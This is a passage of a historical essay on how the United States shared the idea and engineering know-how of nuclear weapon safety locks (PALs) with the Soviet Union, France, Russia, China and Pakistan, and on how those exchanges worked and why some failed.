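| Complex device, such as a strong link or a late PAL | Sharing fails | Sharing is feasible |

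Ding tests this against four American cases involving the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. The test is difficult because governments decide whether their weapons engineers may meet at all. Where there was no contact, the giver may never have wanted to help, in which case Ding's factor and the older explanations would predict the same result. They predict different results only if a government wanted to share a complex device and found that it could not. Pakistan may be such a case. *No PALs For Paks* (2007), an Arms Control Wonk blog post quoting a *New York Times* report, records that the Bush administration debated sharing PALs with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001 and decided that it could not.

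If Ding is right, a government has to start building contacts long before it knows whether it will want to use them, and those contacts are easily lost. The United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for the latest in a series of unofficial dialogues that began in 2018. The participants came from research centres and technical institutes, so some specialists on each side still know one another. By Ding's reasoning, this much contact would be more than enough to pass on an idea but far too little for joint work on the inside of a warhead.

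## Sharing a concept in public: the United States and the Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

In the early 1960s American and Soviet weapons engineers had almost no contact, and American law barred officials from giving the Soviet Union details of weapon design. But the Kennedy administration could still talk in public about how it guarded its own weapons. Between 1961 and 1963 it let the idea behind the permissive action link (PAL) appear in the press and in a speech, then made sure that Soviet officials noticed. The United States handed over no hardware, and the Soviet government did not have to ask for anything or reply.

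### Getting the idea into print

Americans were reading about accidental war before PALs existed. In 1960 Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, wrote an essay on the subject. He had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. A magazine for Air Force readers reprinted the essay with an introduction that listed false alarms and mischief among the dangers. The introduction recommended a force able to survive an attack. Such a force protects leaders from being rushed into a mistake, but it does not stop a crew from firing without orders.

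In 1961 the Pentagon helped to place articles about American safeguards in the press, including the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular weekly. A Soviet reader could learn from them that Washington worried about losing control of its own weapons. There was little hardware to describe, because the idea of the permissive action link (PAL) dated only from December 1960.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered PALs to be put on weapons in NATO, which turned the idea into a programme. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes a memorandum in which Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, set out options for installing the locks in Europe. *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, a White House document, followed in March 1963, and another in August concerned a permissive link for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in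 the United States.

Washington made these decisions for its own reasons, but they also made its later hints to Moscow more believable. If a government recommends a lock to its rival but leaves it off its own weapons, the rival may suspect that the aim is to make the rival's missiles fail. By the end of 1962 the United States was paying to fit PALs to its own weapons and accepting some risk to their readiness.

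### What the Cuban crisis added

In October 1962 Soviet nuclear forces were operating thousands of miles from Moscow, and American officials could not tell how firmly Moscow controlled them. According to Caldwell's account, described earlier, the administration concluded that Soviet leaders also had doubts about their control.

*The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) draws on documents released after the Cold War to describe Soviet control of nuclear weapons in Cuba. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet troops there, never had the authority to use the weapons. Before the crisis, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had considered letting Pliev fire tactical nuclear missiles at an American invasion force if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky's staff drafted the order on 8 September, but Malinovsky did not sign it. On 22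 and 25 October he sent cables forbidding any nuclear use without Moscow's explicit approval.

On 26 October Pliev apparently reported to Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked it to approve this and to let him prepare tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Moscow refused both requests. Kramer did not have Pliev's cable and reconstructs it mainly from Moscow's reply.

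The procedures worked. Soviet troops kept the warheads in separate storage, and Pliev would have needed help all along the chain of command to bypass his orders. But the weapons had no locks, so nothing physical would have stopped officers who agreed to act together.

The day after Pliev's request, a Soviet air-defence unit shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba. The rules of engagement allowed Soviet troops to fire only at American aircraft that were attacking. At first, Khrushchev wrongly believed that Fidel Castro had ordered the shot. The missile was not nuclear, but the incident was unauthorised use in the sense relevant here, because people without the authority to fire did so deliberately. American officials knew at once that they had lost an aircraft but did not know about Pliev's request, so their fear of weak Soviet control rested on much less evidence than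 historians have now.

### The speech at Ann Arbor

On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke at the International Arms Control Symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. His work went well beyond legal advice. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962) lists him as accompanying Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, to a hearing in September. The symposium was a good place for a message to Moscow, since Kennedy sent the symposium a telegram about reducing the risks of war and William Foster, the head of the government's arms control agency, also spoke.

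The Michigan Daily (1962), the university's student newspaper, reported McNaughton's speech the next morning. He described three kinds of restraint that the United States was already practising without negotiation. One was meant to prevent war by accident, which in his usage included unauthorised firing, another to prevent war by miscalculation, and the third to limit the damage if war came anyway. He said the armed forces had both administrative safeguards against accidents ("you may not") and physical ones ("you can not"). His examples of administrative safeguards were the two-person rule, which applied wherever people operated or handled nuclear weapons, and the chain of authority that begins with the president.

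A PAL is meant to physically prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, not just forbid it. Pliev's orders forbade him to use his weapons, but a coded lock would have prevented him from using them unless Moscow sent the code.

The student reporter's article on this speech mentions neither PALs nor any appeal to Moscow, although later accounts treat the speech as the moment when the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs. A Soviet diplomat who relied on the article would have learned about the two-person rule but might have missed the lock. McNaughton may well have been more explicit than the newspaper, which had to fit his argument into part of a column.

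The administration pointed the speech out to Soviet diplomats. Embassies in Washington had more American speeches on defence to read than they could study closely, so the Soviets might otherwise have overlooked this one. Doing so also showed them that the American government wanted them to have the idea. Without that signal, they might have taken the speech for reassurance aimed at American voters.

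There were further attempts in 1963. Later accounts mention that year's Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs, and a meeting in Chicago. Meetings had an advantage over print because listeners could ask what a speaker meant. The accounts also mention an American film about the two-person rule, though the evidence for the film is thin. A film would have suited the rule because it could show two people watching each other at work without revealing anything about a warhead. By 1969, *Newsweek* had covered the effort under the headline "Shh! Let's Tell the Russians".

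### The objection inside the government

Some American officials raised the problem of risk compensation, since Soviet forces with better locks might go to full alert more readily. In this case, those forces belonged to the only country that could destroy the United States.

The Pentagon judged that sharing was still worthwhile. The argument for this judgement is that the United States could not keep Soviet forces off alert by leaving their weapons unlocked. In a bad enough crisis, Soviet leaders would ready their missiles whatever they thought of their controls, and that is when Americans would most want those missiles to have locks. Distrust of their own controls may have limited what Soviet leaders did during the Cuban crisis, but Kramer notes that the Soviet Union did have its forces on some form of alert and ended it only on 21 November.

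McNaughton's remarks on miscalculation point to another reason. He said that each side's fear of a surprise attack fed the other's, and that they could break this cycle if at least one side had time to decide. Missiles that a government can safely disperse and keep ready are harder to destroy on the ground, so its leaders have less need to fire first. This argument is weaker than the previous one, because missiles on alert also leave the other side less time to decide.

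Kramer's dates allow a partial check on the objection. In December 1965 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia to keep nuclear warheads permanently at three sites in the west of the country. Earlier agreements had allowed it to send them only in an emergency. It made a similar arrangement with Hungary at about the same time and with Poland in early 1967. Soviet forces in Europe were therefore becoming readier to use nuclear weapons, as the objectors had feared. But Kramer dates the first locks on Soviet tactical weapons to the early or middle 1970s, several years after the warheads moved forward. The locks cannot have caused the move, although the prospect of getting them might have made it easier to accept. These dates do not show whether the objection was right about long-range missiles, which the Pentagon had most reason to fear.

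### Why the idea was enough

Schelling later remarked that a 12-year-old could grasp the mechanics of a PAL once someone had supplied the concept. This is nearly true of the early device, a coded switch in the arming line. Soviet engineers knew where the arming line ran in their own warheads and could build switches. At most, they lacked the idea that the people who guard and fire a weapon need not be able to arm it.

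A speech can convey the idea of putting locks on weapons without describing any American weapon or helping anyone open an American lock. A public speech also reaches every other government, but that hardly matters here because a lock does not increase a weapon's range or power.

Schelling exaggerated by making the lock sound as simple as its concept. A Soviet team with only the concept would have had to find for itself the kind of flaw that American code-breakers missed in the first coded switch. It would also have had to keep the switch from sticking in the locked position in wartime, and to get codes to units whose radio links might not survive the first hour of a war.

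Publishing the concept passes on none of this. A government might fit a poor lock, believe it to be a good one, and keep its weapons at higher readiness as a result, which could increase the danger from them. A state that publishes the idea of a lock would therefore do well to add advice that is just as easy to include in a speech, that designers should have their lock attacked by people who did not build it.

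The episode fits Ding's prediction that rivals with little technical cooperation can still share simple devices. It is a weak test of the other half of his theory, because the Americans chose a method that did not require trust between engineers and did not try to explain the hard parts of a PAL to Soviet engineers.

### Did the Soviet Union fit such locks?

Stephen Meyer, an American scholar of Soviet nuclear operations, found evidence that it did, drawing partly on an article by Vladimir Tolubko, a general in the Soviet missile forces. Kramer's notes on the Cuban crisis cite a Tolubko article from 19 November 1963 in *Krasnaya zvezda*, the Soviet armed forces newspaper, which may or may not be the one Meyer used.

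Tolubko's article appeared eleven months to the day after McNaughton's Ann Arbor speech, which is very little time to take up a foreign idea, design a lock and fit it to missiles already in service. If Tolubko was describing devices that his forces already had, Soviet engineers had probably begun before McNaughton spoke, which weakens the case for crediting the Americans. But he may have been describing procedures or plans. A newspaper article by a serving general is also poor evidence of what was inside a missile. Soviet officers had good reason to tell the world that their weapons were under control, especially once the Americans had raised the question.

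Kramer gives later dates. He writes that in the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union began fitting its strategic missiles with electronic devices against unauthorised use, and that its tactical weapons had them by the early to middle 1970s. He had more access to Eastern European archives than earlier writers, so he is more reliable on how Moscow ran its nuclear forces in the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern Europe. But he cites no source for these dates, and he warns that the most important documents are in Moscow, where access was still poor in 1995.

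Soviet forces probably had locks of some kind by the 1970s. It is much less certain how well they worked or how closely they resembled American PALs.

It is even harder to tell whether the American hints made any difference. Kramer attributes the Soviet locks to the Cuban crisis and gives American advice no part in the decision. In his view, Soviet leaders learned from the crisis how easily a local commander or an ally could pull them into a nuclear war, and concluded that keeping warheads apart from missiles was no longer enough. The crisis came two months before McNaughton's speech, and the locks came years after both, so the order of events fits either explanation.

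Schelling's remark also counts against the American claim to credit. If the mechanics of a coded lock are so obvious, Soviet engineers with a new reason to want one could have thought of it themselves. The Soviet Union also fitted locks to its weapons in a different order. The United States began with its weapons in Europe, where allied soldiers were close by. By Kramer's dates, the Soviet Union began with strategic missiles and reached its tactical weapons last, although the Cuban crisis had made it worry most about weapons stationed abroad.

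News that the United States was spending heavily on locks could still have helped a Soviet official argue for the expense. Moscow could have responded to the crisis with tighter custody alone, and in Eastern Europe it went a long way in that direction. It refused its allies any say over nuclear weapons, and local officers could not enter the storage bunkers or even provide the guards. A government with such strict custody might have thought locks unnecessary. Nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that the American example influenced the decision. A memorandum citing McNaughton, or a Soviet design that followed an American description, would be evidence that it did.

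The case for the American decision does not depend on knowing whether the hints led the Soviet Union to adopt locks sooner, because giving them took only some articles, a speech and a few conversations. Suppose that the chance of an unauthorised Soviet launch was one in 10,000 a year, that locks would remove 80% of that risk, and that such a launch would start a war killing 50 million people. Introducing the locks a year earlier would then save 4,000 lives on average. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that the hints had this effect, they would still save an expected 400 lives. These figures are invented and ignore any rise in Soviet readiness, which could cancel the gain. But they illustrate why a government can reasonably publish an idea like this one even if it thinks its rival will probably develop it independently.

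Publication also spared the Soviet government the embarrassment of accepting help, because its officials could read a speech without admitting to a problem. Soviet delegates showed no interest in PALs at the talks that led to the 1971 agreement on accidental war. They may have had little to learn, because according to Kramer's dates Soviet missiles were already getting locks by then. They may also have been unwilling to tell Americans how their weapons worked, or to admit that control of them had ever been in doubt.

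## Guiding another state's engineers without handing over designs: France and Russia

When a state publishes the idea of a lock, the other side's engineers still have to find the faults in their own version. For a strong link or a later permissive action link (PAL), finding those faults is most of the work. The United States has tried two ways of helping with this work without sharing its designs. In the 1970s, American experts commented on what French engineers told them. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together, mostly on the equipment around a warhead and occasionally on the warhead itself.

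### Twenty questions with France

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1968, and for most of that time the United States refused to help. President Nixon changed the policy. In "The Covert French Connection", a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*, the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman reported that American help to French nuclear forces began under Nixon and continued under his successors. Ullman relied largely on interviews with officials he did not name, and declassified papers from the Nixon years have since confirmed the outline of his account.

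The method was negative guidance, which means telling another state's engineers whether they are on the right track without giving them designs. People also called it "twenty questions", after the parlour game. A session went roughly like this:

1. French engineers described a problem and the solution they had in mind.
2. American specialists, who knew how their own laboratories had dealt with the problem, judged whether the French solution would work.
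3. They told the French whether to carry on or think again, but not what the United States had done instead.
4. The French revised the design and could come back with the next version.

For example, a French engineer might have expected the heat of a fire to melt soldered joints and so disable a warhead's circuits. An American who had seen Sandia's room of charred circuit boards could have replied that he would not count on it. He could not have mentioned the boards, produced a drawing or quoted a test result, but the French would have known to test their own circuits in a fire.

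American law allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally only under a formal agreement that Congress had a chance to block, and France had no agreement that covered design. The argument for negative guidance was that it needed no such agreement because the designs under discussion were French. This reading was convenient but not obviously right. An opinion based on secret American tests arguably conveys Restricted Data, because even a single word reveals part of what the tests found. Because the talks were secret, nobody was in a position to challenge it in court.

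Yes-or-no answers can save another state's engineers years of testing. Suppose French engineers have sixteen possible layouts for the barrier that keeps stray current away from the detonators, only one layout is sound, and building and burning a test model takes six months. Testing the layouts one at a time would take a little over eight attempts on average, or about four years. If the engineers could ask yes-or-no questions that each ruled out half of the remaining layouts, they would need only four questions, because 2⁴ = 16. Twenty such questions could identify one design among about a million.

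Negative guidance helps only engineers who are already good, because they have to think of the sixteen layouts themselves. They must also describe their own weapon to the people they are asking. France could accept doing this with an ally, though probably without enthusiasm.

Hints can help engineers make a warhead smaller as easily as they can help make it safer, and Ullman reported that American help to France extended to missiles and warhead design. Safety came up as early as 1971, when John Morse complained about American delay. But the open accounts cover missiles and warheads in much more detail than locks, so it is hard to tell how much French safety engineering gained. The United States could accept better French weapons much more easily than it could have accepted better Soviet ones.

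### A cable at the test site

Soviet engineers were unwilling to describe a warhead to Americans and ask for help finding its faults, and the two sides first worked together on measuring nuclear explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each government let the other measure the force of an explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The experiment was meant to settle how the two countries could check a treaty limit on underground tests. The Americans favoured the hydrodynamic method, in which engineers bury a cable near the nuclear device and time the shock wave as it crushes the cable.

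*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of eleven Russians and eleven Americans who took part in the laboratories' cooperation or oversaw it. One of them, Evgeny Avrorin of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, recalled a Soviet worry that the cables used to measure an explosion would also pick up electromagnetic interference from it, which might carry secret information about the device. At first the Soviet side found it hard even to explain the worry without giving something away. Then the engineers noticed that the measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the pulse, so they could filter it out.

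The two sides had agreed on the one quantity they needed and removed the rest of the signal, which is a more dependable safeguard than asking experts to be careful about what they say. Avrorin thought the trust the experiment built mattered more than the measurement. His colleague Rodion Voznyuk expected at the time that it would be a one-off, soon forgotten.

Nearly everyone in the roundtable had worked on the programmes it describes, and Hecker directed Los Alamos when they began. They spoke between 2012 and 2015, about twenty years after the main events, and most of them plainly missed the work. Their accounts are good evidence of how the laboratories dealt with each other, but weaker evidence of whether Russian warheads became safer.

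### Equipment that goes around the weapon

Viktor Mikhailov, who would soon be Russia's minister of atomic energy, brought a Soviet delegation to Washington in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. Congress was debating the Nunn–Lugar programme, and Mikhailov asked for emergency-response equipment and plutonium containers.

Nunn–Lugar was well suited to requests like these. It supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire during transport, equipment to make railcars more secure, and tools for accident teams. All of this was used outside the weapon, so American suppliers needed to know very little about what was inside.

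Jerry Freedman, a Sandia engineer, worked on a container to protect pits, the fissile cores of dismantled warheads, in a crash or fire. He remembered the size of the Russian pits and the heat they gave off as sensitive subjects. A container must fit its contents and get rid of their heat, so its designers need a figure for each. That figure can be an upper limit, which reveals less than a measurement.

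Blankets could protect a warhead from bullets, but making its wiring safe in a fire required engineers to discuss the warhead itself. A programme for delivering equipment gave them little occasion to do so. The Russian side raised this gap first. In December 1992 a delegation came to Sandia to review the container's impact and fire tests, then went on to Los Alamos, where the visitors asked to speak privately about dismantling warheads. Rady Ilkaev, from the weapons institute at Sarov, said that cooperation on such a sensitive subject would need careful management, and suggested several topics. Paul White of Los Alamos took the proposal to Washington and waited for an answer.

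### Seminars before a treaty

While Washington considered the proposal, Sandia began without a formal agreement. Early in 1993 it started the Surety Technology Initiative ("surety" is the laboratory's word for safety and security together), paid for it from internal funds and brought in Los Alamos and Livermore. David Nokes, who ran the initiative, recalled that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve it and nobody there would forbid it. The State Department permitted joint seminars.

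Six Americans met about thirty Russians in Ekaterinburg in July 1993. They agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and transport, which engineers can discuss at length without mentioning any particular warhead. By the end of September, the initiative had forty projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and Nokes and his colleagues had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

These sums were tiny by the standards of either weapons programme, but Voznyuk valued the seminars because they showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk to Americans without breaking the rules. Those officers could have stopped the cooperation at any time, and a written assurance would probably not have persuaded them.

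The formal talks then went quickly. The Russians proposed a draft in October 1993, and the two sides agreed on a text after three rounds of negotiation in the first half of 1994. On 16 December 1994 Mikhailov and the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX). It had three working groups, each with a Russian and an American chairman. One dealt with safety during dismantlement, another with protecting weapons by external means, and the third with emergency response and the handling of sensitive information.

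Progress towards the warhead itself was much slower. In June 2000, seven and a half years after Ilkaev had raised the subject, the laboratories met in Sarov for their first formal workshop on the safety of dismantling nuclear weapons. White remembered it as the only such workshop.

High explosive sometimes sticks to other parts of a warhead, and removing it by force is undesirable. At the meeting, specialists from Livermore described how they dissolved it with an industrial solvent, and the Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift". The technique depends on the explosive's chemistry rather than on how the warhead's parts fit together, so the Americans could explain it without revealing their design. John Ruminer of Los Alamos, who led the American delegation, went home convinced that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as his own country's.

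### Watching a warhead in its container

The longest joint effort on a single system concerned warheads in storage and on the road. It began with the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which Russian weapons institutes and commercial firms designed to monitor the condition of a warhead inside its container. Such a monitor can warn guards that a container is overheating, has been struck or is no longer closed. It cannot prevent a detonation, but it helps people notice problems sooner. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* lists similar aims for related work between Sandia and Sarov: prompt safety information, less radiation exposure for staff and less frequent handling of the material.

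Sandia was developing its own monitor, the T-1, at the same time. Its Russian partner in this work was VNIIA, a Moscow institute with a similar role. Andrey Sviridov, a VNIIA engineer, said that Sandia sent a T-1 to Moscow, VNIIA sent an AMIS to Sandia, and each laboratory tested the other's equipment. Both systems worked and had similar functions. Sandia could test AMIS without a Russian warhead because a monitor reacts to heat or movement regardless of what is in the container.

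The partners then took AMIS to the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry that stores and transports nuclear warheads. The project, called TOBOS after a Russian acronym that means roughly "technologies for the safety of dangerous systems", also brought in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency on the American side. Engineers tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. Sviridov believed it was the only project under the agreement in which both countries' weapons laboratories and military agencies took an active part. He also said that work to introduce some of the technologies at defence ministry sites continued after the project ended. That is the best evidence of adoption, though it comes from an engineer at the institute that developed the equipment.

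Each side showed the other a finished device and its test results but did not discuss its warheads. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the exchange at Sarov, said the Russians sorted information into three kinds: what they could never share, what they could share only with American specialists, and what they could share with anyone. A public speech can include only information fit for everyone, so exchanges between laboratories are useful mainly for what specialists can tell each other in confidence.

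Sandia had a working system, but using American monitors would have required a Russian officer to leave foreign electronics beside a live warhead for years. Such equipment could contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets the supplier spy on a device or disable it. Even without a backdoor, a monitor that reports where warheads are would be a valuable target for American intelligence. An American designer would also have needed the dimensions of Russian containers, vehicles and storage racks. By building the system themselves, the Russians could keep those details secret and repair the equipment without American help. VNIIA presented the part that monitors warheads in transit in a conference paper, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005), which Sandia issued under an American government contract.

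TOBOS fits Ding's view that engineers who have worked together for years can share more than a concept. But it is not the hardest test of that view, because the monitor stayed outside the warhead. Nobody in the roundtable described a joint project on a strong link.

### How to run such an exchange

A laboratory that wanted to repeat the parts that worked could proceed as follows.

1. Begin with something empty. After a workshop in November 1996, Sandia and the Sarov institute each fitted sensors to an empty container for nuclear material and put the readings on the internet by satellite. Sandia Lab News reported on the ceremony that marked the end of the first year's work. An empty container has no secrets in it, but the engineers still have to agree on equipment and find out whether their partners do what they promise.

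2. Agree on the vocabulary and the limits. The engineers in Ekaterinburg wanted a joint glossary, and they had good reason, because Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. A Russian who offers to discuss *bezopasnost* may mean fires, thieves or both. Each side should also settle with its security officers, before the first meeting, which subjects its engineers may discuss and with whom. Mikhailov did this when VNIIA's Arkady Brish went to lecture in the United States, telling him to explain broad approaches and leave out the details.

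3. Reduce every measurement to what the task requires. The filter of 1988 is the model.

4. Have the recipient build the hardware. The giver can pay for some of the work, comment on designs and provide its own system for comparison. The recipient's engineers also acquire the tacit knowledge they will need when the device goes wrong.

5. Exchange finished equipment and test it. Each side learns whether the other's device performs as described without having to see how its designers arrived at it. But two systems that pass the same tests may share a weakness that neither side thought to look for. A laboratory test also does not prove that the army later installs the same device. The partners could deal with the first problem by asking each laboratory to try to defeat the other's system, though a state may not want a rival to become good at defeating the equipment that guards its warheads.

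6. Bring in the people who will use the device. VNIIA could develop a monitor, but only the defence ministry could put it beside a warhead.

Both sides also have to gain. Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, told American officials that one-sided benefits would breed suspicion. The swap of monitors met this condition because Sandia received a Russian system in return for its own. Costs were harder to share equally. Russia was originally supposed to pay part of them, but in the 1990s it mostly could not, and Vorontsova thought this inequality always affected the relationship.

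*The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) treats personal relationships and trust as integral to the laboratories' success. The roundtable supports this view, although people who enjoyed working together will naturally remember the friendships. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice-president who paid for the first seminars, also set less sentimental rules for his staff, who were to treat the Russians with respect, bargain hard and always keep their word.

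It appeared to the Russians that American officials had broken the last of these rules over computers. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed that the United States would supply them with modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the computers never arrived. Freedman recalled that this remained a sore point for years. The refusal was defensible because fast computers can also help to simulate nuclear explosions, but American officials should have checked the export rules before letting the Russians believe they would get them.

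### How the exchange came apart

By the time the agreement came up for renewal in 2000, its success had made people want to use it for other purposes. The two governments extended it and added cooperation on dismantling warheads, in wording that White called deliberately ambiguous. The ambiguity made the renewed agreement easier to sign, but also opened it to a different subject, transparency, which here means letting one state confirm that the other has dismantled its warheads.

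Safety and transparency require different kinds of openness. An engineer can explain how to keep a warhead from burning without saying how many warheads there are or proving that a particular object is one, but an inspector confirming a dismantlement needs evidence about the particular object. Voznyuk said that it was hard to keep such work at the level of concepts, and that the Russian authorities turned down a proposal to model dismantlement on computers. The laboratories still carried out dozens of transparency projects and workshops, but neither government has put the results to practical use.

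The Americans in the roundtable mostly blamed this loss of focus. Around 2000, the programme gained new money, more laboratories and closer supervision from Washington, and Robert Huelskamp of Sandia thought the exchange part of the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange had disappeared. Hagengruber, who was angrier, blamed naive and wasteful government involvement, as well as companies and former officials who tried to profit from the relationship. In his view, they gave the Russian security service cause to become stricter. He was defending a programme he had started, but Vorontsova, from the Russian side, also complained that the work had drifted away from warhead safety.

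Legal disputes further damaged the exchange. According to Freedman, by the 2003 fiscal year worries about liability were making contracts harder to approve on both sides. Voznyuk recalled that in the same year politicians told the Russian institutes to sign no new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005, and in 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property. These proposals came three years after the instruction to the institutes, so they cannot have caused it, but they may have ended the exchange for good, and some people blame them for the failure to revive it.

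The Russians also needed the money less. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and payment had drawn his institute in when even modest contracts were a great help. By the early 2000s his engineers were more interested in the science, and the American laboratories were slowing down. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and closed the work in an orderly way by 2009.

The programme might have lasted longer if the governments had put transparency into a separate agreement. The Russian authorities could then have refused the transparency projects without endangering the monitors and the fire-safety seminars. They might still have ended everything as the security service grew stricter, but a narrow agreement would have given them fewer reasons to do so.

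### Contact in 2025 and 2026

Joint work on protecting nuclear material continued after the warhead exchange ended. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes more than two decades of American and Russian work on modern security and accounting systems, and lists the conflict in Ukraine among the difficulties ahead. At the end of 2014, Russia told the United States that it would stop most of the joint work at its nuclear sites. In 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research that could have supported new visits between laboratories. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the American government wound down official research ties with Russian state institutions.

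Much of the remaining legal framework has gone too. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Neither government has announced a successor to the warhead exchange. Under a 1988 agreement, they notify each other before testing long-range missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. These notifications reduce the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they pass between duty officers and do not bring the two countries' weapons engineers into contact.

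The people who knew each other have also died or are growing old. Brish died in 2016 and Avrorin in 2018, and an engineer who was thirty when the ministers signed the agreement is now over sixty. New partners would probably have to begin with containers and transport, as their predecessors did, and it took those predecessors more than seven years to progress from these topics to their only workshop on dismantling warheads.

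## Why complex devices did not reach China or Pakistan

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, but Washington refused. The request came about ten years before American and Russian weapons laboratories began to work together on safety. Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, later received American training, fences and detectors worth almost $100 million, but no locks for its warheads. In both cases, American weapons specialists wanted to share more than their government allowed.

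### The request from Lop Nur

Harold Agnew, who had left Los Alamos in 1979, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) retells the visit from Agnew's recollections. Chinese engineers let him walk through the tunnels and asked him many questions about American weapons. He did not answer most of them, but he took a request for help with PALs back to Washington. Department of Energy officials turned it down, saying the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) did not allow such help.

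The treaty was a weak reason to withhold help, because its ban on helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons does not apply to China. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, but it still allowed officials to explain the principle of a coded lock, which the Kennedy administration had deliberately explained to the Soviet Union twenty years earlier.

Agnew also brought home rock cores from the test site, with his hosts' permission, and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. The rock around an underground explosion affects the strength of the seismic waves that reach distant instruments, so samples collected on a friendly visit about safety could help American analysts estimate the power of Chinese tests.

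### What China needed and what Washington feared

In May 1989 Chinese leaders ordered the army to enforce martial law against the protesters in Beijing. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best formations, refused to lead his troops into the city. His refusal showed the leaders that they could not count on every commander, though there is no public evidence that anyone lost control of a nuclear weapon that spring. If the army had split and a faction had seized warheads, coded locks would have made them much harder to use.

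China's warheads also seem to have had little built-in protection against accidents. In 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy based on their conversations with Chinese weapons scientists. They concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked both one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. The Chinese scientists wanted to cooperate on the safety and security of the weapons themselves.

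The Clinton administration decided that sharing PALs with China was too risky. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a *New York Times* investigation (Sanger and Broad, 2007), reports that experts in the administration feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show China how American systems worked.

The second fear was weaker than it had been in Cold War Europe, where Soviet troops might have overrun American weapons depots. The United States withdrew its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, so Chinese soldiers were unlikely to get access to a locked American weapon. China could still have passed what it learned to someone else, but a spy or thief would also have needed to reach a weapon.

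China's tests at Lop Nur further supported the fear of better warheads. When Hecker took a delegation to the weapons laboratories at Mianyang in October 1994, his hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make safety improvements before a test ban took effect. China carried out a test that week without telling the visitors. According to a 2025 history by the physicist Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated the principles of a new generation of warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive high explosive. The series included real safety work, but it also made Chinese warheads smaller and lighter.

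An American engineer who helped a Chinese colleague fit a lock or a safer explosive in those years would have been advising on a warhead that China was still designing. The risk would have been lower with an old warhead that China did not intend to change.

### A narrow exchange

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, describes the exchange in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). The three American weapons laboratories worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange. Each side paid for its own contribution, and no American money went to China.

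Hecker had recommended four subjects: basic science, converting military facilities to civilian work, controlling nuclear materials, and weapon safety. The State Department restricted the first stage to arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans could discuss guarding nuclear material and checking the reliability of the people who handle it, but they could not discuss the internal parts of a warhead.

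The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material in it and the instruments to measure that material. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Without either side having to explain a weapon, they showed Chinese officials how to combine these parts into a system that would detect if someone entered the room or removed something.

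The restriction excluded most of the people who would have had to install a lock on a weapon. Hu Side, who had headed the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The rest were responsible for the weapons and were more interested in fundamental science. Hecker had hoped that working together on such science would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later, as it had in Russia. Instead, the Americans lost the ties they had formed with Chinese weapons designers because of the close oversight.

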